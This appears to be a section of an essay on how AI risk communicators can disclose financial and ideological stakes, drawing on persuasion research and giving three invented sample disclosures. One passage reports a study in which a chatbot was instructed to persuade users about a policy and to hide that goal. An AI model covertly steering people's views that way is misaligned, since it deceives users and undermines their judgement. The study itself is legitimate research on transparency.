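Giving both explanations worked no better than giving one, and it produced slightly less trust in the pooled data, which include a second experiment that tested both together. This may be because both explanations gave the same impression. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues asked students whether Brian had thought carefully about the morality of the case. Students who read about his investigation rated him 6.46 on average, close to the 6.28 from those who read his moral reasons and well above the 4.93 from those who read the plain confession.

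Someone with a stake can't easily copy Brian's account of his investigation, because people already know their own salaries. A nonprofit could come close by going through its accounts and reporting what share of its money came from each donor. Brian's explanation of why he was disclosing is easier to copy. He gave moral reasons, but an AI communicator could say "you should know this before you decide how much weight to give me", which is about the listeners' needs instead of the speaker's virtue. That seems safer when critics like Sacks are ready to mock claims of pure motives, but nobody has compared the two kinds of explanation.

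The reason a speaker gives for disclosing also has to be true. Some reasons would reflect badly on the speaker, and Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues give the example of a person who confesses because an employee has threatened to expose them. A speaker who discloses a grant because a reporter has just asked about it shouldn't claim to be following their conscience.

The evidence for mentioning a safeguard is weaker. In the pooled data, people trusted the wrongdoer no more when he had repaired the harm, for example by returning the money. This comparison is rough, because whether he repaired it mostly varied between experiments rather than within them. Strategic Management Society's *Disclosing business risks to investors is a winning strategy for successful crowdfunding* describes a study of 300 crowdfunding campaigns. Those that paired a risk with positive information did better, but well-run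 campaigns may be more likely to pair the two. The best reason to mention a safeguard is that it helps listeners judge how far the stake could have affected the warning.

### When candour looks like a sales technique

People who warn about AI usually want something from their listeners, such as support for a law. *The Disclosure-Dislike Effect* (Achar, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines how people respond when influencers, entrepreneurs and marketers share personal vulnerabilities. These disclosures could make people suspect manipulation, and they then liked the speakers less, found them less persuasive and were less interested in buying from them or funding their projects. Suspicion was greater when the speaker could have controlled the problem, for instance through lifestyle choices. Problems with uncontrollable causes, such as genetic conditions, brought sympathy instead.

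A speaker who mentions owning shares isn't revealing a vulnerability or asking for sympathy, and listeners can use the information to judge the argument. This holds even though a stake looks like the worse kind of disclosure on this account, since people choose their employers and, to some extent, their donors. The result is a better reason to avoid wrapping a disclosure in a personal story than to avoid disclosing a stake. An executive who describes his sleepless nights before he mentions his shares would be combining a stake with the kind of appeal that made people suspicious.

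*Too much information* reports a similar problem in four studies with 888 participants. When influencers shared more about their private lives while promoting products, and in more depth, people found it inappropriate and trusted them less. Admitting personal flaws doesn't help much either. In *Pitch imperfect*, Howe and Menges found that entrepreneurs asking for money won no investment by admitting to flaws like arrogance, and could win some by admitting to flaws like insecurity or disorganisation only from investors who had the same flaw.

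A long disclosure may also make a speaker seem too intent on persuading people. *Fifteen Reasons You Should Read This Paper* (2025) reports that giving more arguments made people see a speaker as more expert but also as more intent on persuading them. By analogy, a speaker who lists six safeguards may seem to be trying too hard to prove their honesty, so one or two are probably enough.

Disclosing an intent to persuade may make a message less persuasive. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults discussed a policy with a chatbot that argued for it. Some saw no label, some saw a prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated, and others saw both the label and the chatbot's instructions, which included its goal of persuading them and an order to hide that goal. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 with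 no label, 13.1 with the label alone and 6.3 with the label and instructions. Participants who saw the instructions also found the conversation more manipulative and wanted stronger penalties for the campaign behind it.

Nearly everyone knew without being told that they were talking to an AI, so they learned nothing from the label. An executive who names a famous employer is probably also telling listeners what they already know, and can expect little harm or credit for it. Revealing a purpose that listeners hadn't suspected hurts the speaker more. Disclosure should hurt an AI risk communicator less than it hurt the chatbot, because the chatbot had been ordered to hide its purpose, which is unusually damning, while a communicator who openly asks for a law has already revealed theirs.

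### When and where

Experiments have tested disclosing an interest before a critic raises it, but apparently not where in a speech or article the disclosure should come. In older research on persuasion, a speaker with low credibility who argued against the audience's views was more persuasive if people learned who the speaker was only after the message. A company executive addressing sceptics might therefore be more persuasive if he disclosed his shares last. But his listeners would have good reason to feel tricked, so he should mention the shares before he recommends anything.

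Where a disclosure appears matters because few people look up one they don't know exists. A speaker should disclose aloud, since a recording may not show the slides. An author's note under an article usually names an employer but not what the employer stands to gain, and many readers stop before they reach it, so the stake should go in the text. A witness at a hearing can put the details in the written testimony but should repeat the main stake in the opening remarks, which reporters are more likely to hear. The full list, with amounts and dates, can go on a website, but it can't replace the other disclosures, as the 2017 grant page that mentioned Holden Karnofsky's engagement shows. A short post has room for a clause such as "I own shares in the company" and a link to the list.

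### Whether to mention critics

Inoculation can spread an accusation, so a speaker addressing a general audience can disclose the stake without mentioning the accusation. If the audience already knows the accusation, the speaker can grant that it raises a fair question and then answer it.

Pointing out that critics have interests too seems to help little. *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* reports an experiment in which people rated their trust in a scientist whose claim someone else disputed. They trusted the scientist slightly more when the other person had a vested interest (6.32, against 6.05 without one), and only people with greater scientific literacy were sensitive to this. The difference was larger when the other person's expertise was unrelated to the claim (6.54, against 5.83 for a relevant expert). A speaker therefore gains more if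 critics don't know the subject than if they have a vested interest. Attacking critics' motives also invites them to attack the speaker's.

### Three sample disclosures

The people, figures and organisations in these samples are invented. A nonprofit with one dominant funder could say:

> The Marlow Fund gave us 68% of our budget last year, and its founder owns shares in Corvid AI, which might gain from the law I'm recommending. That could make us too keen on the law and too gentle with Corvid. The fund doesn't see our reports before we publish them. The test results I'll describe come from a government laboratory, which has put them online.

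Saying that the fund provides "68% of our budget" shows how much the group depends on it, which "we receive philanthropic support" would not. Naming the fund alone would not tell listeners about its founder's shares. Critics made this kind of connection between Anthropic, Jaan Tallinn and the groups his fund supported.

Listeners learn from "too keen on the law and too gentle with Corvid" which way the money might push the group. Reynolds and Soedamah-Muthu would probably object that the audience should judge whether interests compete, since speakers may be biased about their own bias. But the sentence leaves open whether the group is biased. Few listeners would work out on their own how a donor's shares could affect advice about a law, and now they can check whether the group ever criticises Corvid.

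The safeguard in this disclosure is the statement "The fund doesn't see our reports." In the survey by Barrios and colleagues, trust fell sharply when a company kept the right to review a paper, so it seems worth ruling out such review. The safeguard is partial, because the fund can still stop paying. If the group had published a report that embarrassed Corvid, mentioning it would be stronger. The final sentence points readers to evidence that neither the group nor its funder produced.

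A researcher from the effective altruism community could say:

> A grant from the Marlow Fund pays my salary until next June. I also came to this field through effective altruism, a movement in which many people think AI could be catastrophic, and most of my close colleagues belong to it. If the danger were smaller than we believe, I might be slow to notice. Two researchers who doubt the danger reviewed this paper, and I have published their comments with it. The code is public, so anyone can rerun the experiment.

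She discloses the money first, in its own sentence. She includes "until next June" so listeners know that the fund will soon decide whether to keep paying her. She explains effective altruism in a clause because many listeners won't know the term and others will know it only as an insult. The Dr. Lohr studies suggest that this sentence will raise trust among people who like the movement and lower it among people who don't. She leaves out her friendships and her diet because they have no bearing on the experiment. If her husband worked for an AI company, she would have to say so, because their household would depend on the company's success.

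"I might be slow to notice" describes a mistake an honest person in her position could make. It probably won't win over sceptics if they respond as investors did to entrepreneurs' flaws. The reviewers are a better safeguard than colleagues from the movement, although she could still have picked two mild sceptics. Most listeners can't run her code, so once another laboratory has repeated the experiment, she should mention that instead.

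An executive of an AI company could say:

> I own about 1% of Corvid AI, worth roughly $300 million. The licence I'm proposing would cost us $5 million a year, which we can easily afford and some of our rivals can't, so I could profit from it even if I'm wrong about the danger. That's why I'm also asking you to make companies like mine liable for the damage our models do. Government testers found the fault I'm going to describe, and they published their report without needing our permission.

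He starts with his shares because they are his largest interest. When he says "which we can easily afford and some of our rivals can't," he raises the charge of regulatory capture himself, a point that Clark's essay left out. Critics would quote "I could profit from it even if I'm wrong," but it is also what listeners need to know.

Liability would cost Corvid more as its models spread, so asking for it is evidence against the charge that he only wants rules that hurt his rivals. The request helps him only if the company means it. If Corvid's lobbyists were quietly opposing liability and a reporter found out, he would be harmed more than if he had never mentioned his shares. The phrase "without needing our permission" addresses the worry that a company can influence its testers by threatening to end their access.

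### Objections

The most practical objection is that disclosure takes time away from the warning. Each of these samples is 68 to 84 words long and takes about half a minute to say. That is a fortieth of a twenty-minute talk but a tenth of a five-minute statement to a committee. A witness with only five minutes can shorten the disclosure to the stake and its direction ("I own 1% of Corvid AI, which could profit from this licence") and put the rest in writing. The sentence about evidence doesn't really add time, because the warning needs it anyway.

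Disclosure also gives critics lines to quote out of context. A critic could post only the executive's sentence "I could profit from it even if I'm wrong about the danger", without mentioning liability or the government testers. No wording can prevent this, but a speaker can make each sentence fair on its own, as the executive's is. He loses little by disclosing his shares if critics would have found them anyway, since they can no longer say he hid them. If they probably wouldn't have, the quotation is a disadvantage he could have avoided, and honesty is a better reason than strategy for accepting it.

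Another objection is that a disclosure may look staged. This objection has the best evidence behind it, because the tactic stopped working in the mock trial by Dolnik and colleagues once the opposing lawyer pointed it out. It may help to start disclosing before any controversy and to use the same dull sentence each time, as Casey Newton does about his partner's job. My guess is that critics will find it harder to call a sentence a manoeuvre if the speaker has repeated it to friendly audiences for two years. This approach won't help someone whose first disclosure comes in the middle of a dispute.

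Disclosure is more work for small groups than for large ones. A large company has lawyers to prepare its disclosures, while a nonprofit with three employees has to find the time. Groups can reduce the work by listing only funding that bears on their topic and updating the list once a year. Percentages also make small groups look worse, since a $300,000 grant is 75% of a $400,000 budget but only 0.03% of a $1 billion budget. That comparison is fair, because the small group does depend more on its donor. Donors who want privacy are a harder problem. A group can reasonably keep small gifts anonymous, but if an anonymous donor provides most of its money, listeners can't judge what the donor stands to gain.

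### Leaving out the stake that matters most

A disclosure can follow all this advice and still mislead. Suppose the executive of Corvid AI said, early and precisely, "The company pays me $1 million a year", but didn't mention his shares, which would gain $30 million if his proposal raised the company's value by 10%. Listeners who took the salary to be his whole interest would discount his advice too little. They might also trust him more for his candour, and so could end up more misled than if he had said nothing.

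Because this section's advice is partly about what works, there is a strong temptation to disclose whichever fact will sound best. That fact is likely to be mildly embarrassing and harmless, such as an old consultancy or membership of an unpopular movement. Speakers should instead begin with the fact listeners would be angriest to learn later, even when a critic is unlikely to find it.

Confidentiality agreements prevent some speakers from disclosing their interests. Reynolds and Soedamah-Muthu recommend that authors in this position say so. A former employee of an AI company could do the same, unless the agreement itself is secret.

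Disclosure may also reduce the influence of a good warning, much as the chatbot lost half its effect when participants saw its instructions. Some of that loss is appropriate, because listeners should discount a warning when its source has something to gain. *Argumentation Explicitness and Persuasive Effect* (1998) similarly argues that advocates should state their views openly so that others can examine them, whether or not this persuades anyone.

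In person, a disclosure can also put pressure on listeners. In six experiments, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013, *The burden of disclosure*) found that people who learned of an adviser's conflict of interest could trust the advice less yet feel more pressure to follow it, because they felt obliged to help the adviser. A nonprofit director who tells a sympathetic legislator "we'll lose our grant if this bill fails" discloses a stake but also asks for a favour. She could instead say that the grant pays for her work on the bill, and that the legislator should look at the government's test results before deciding.
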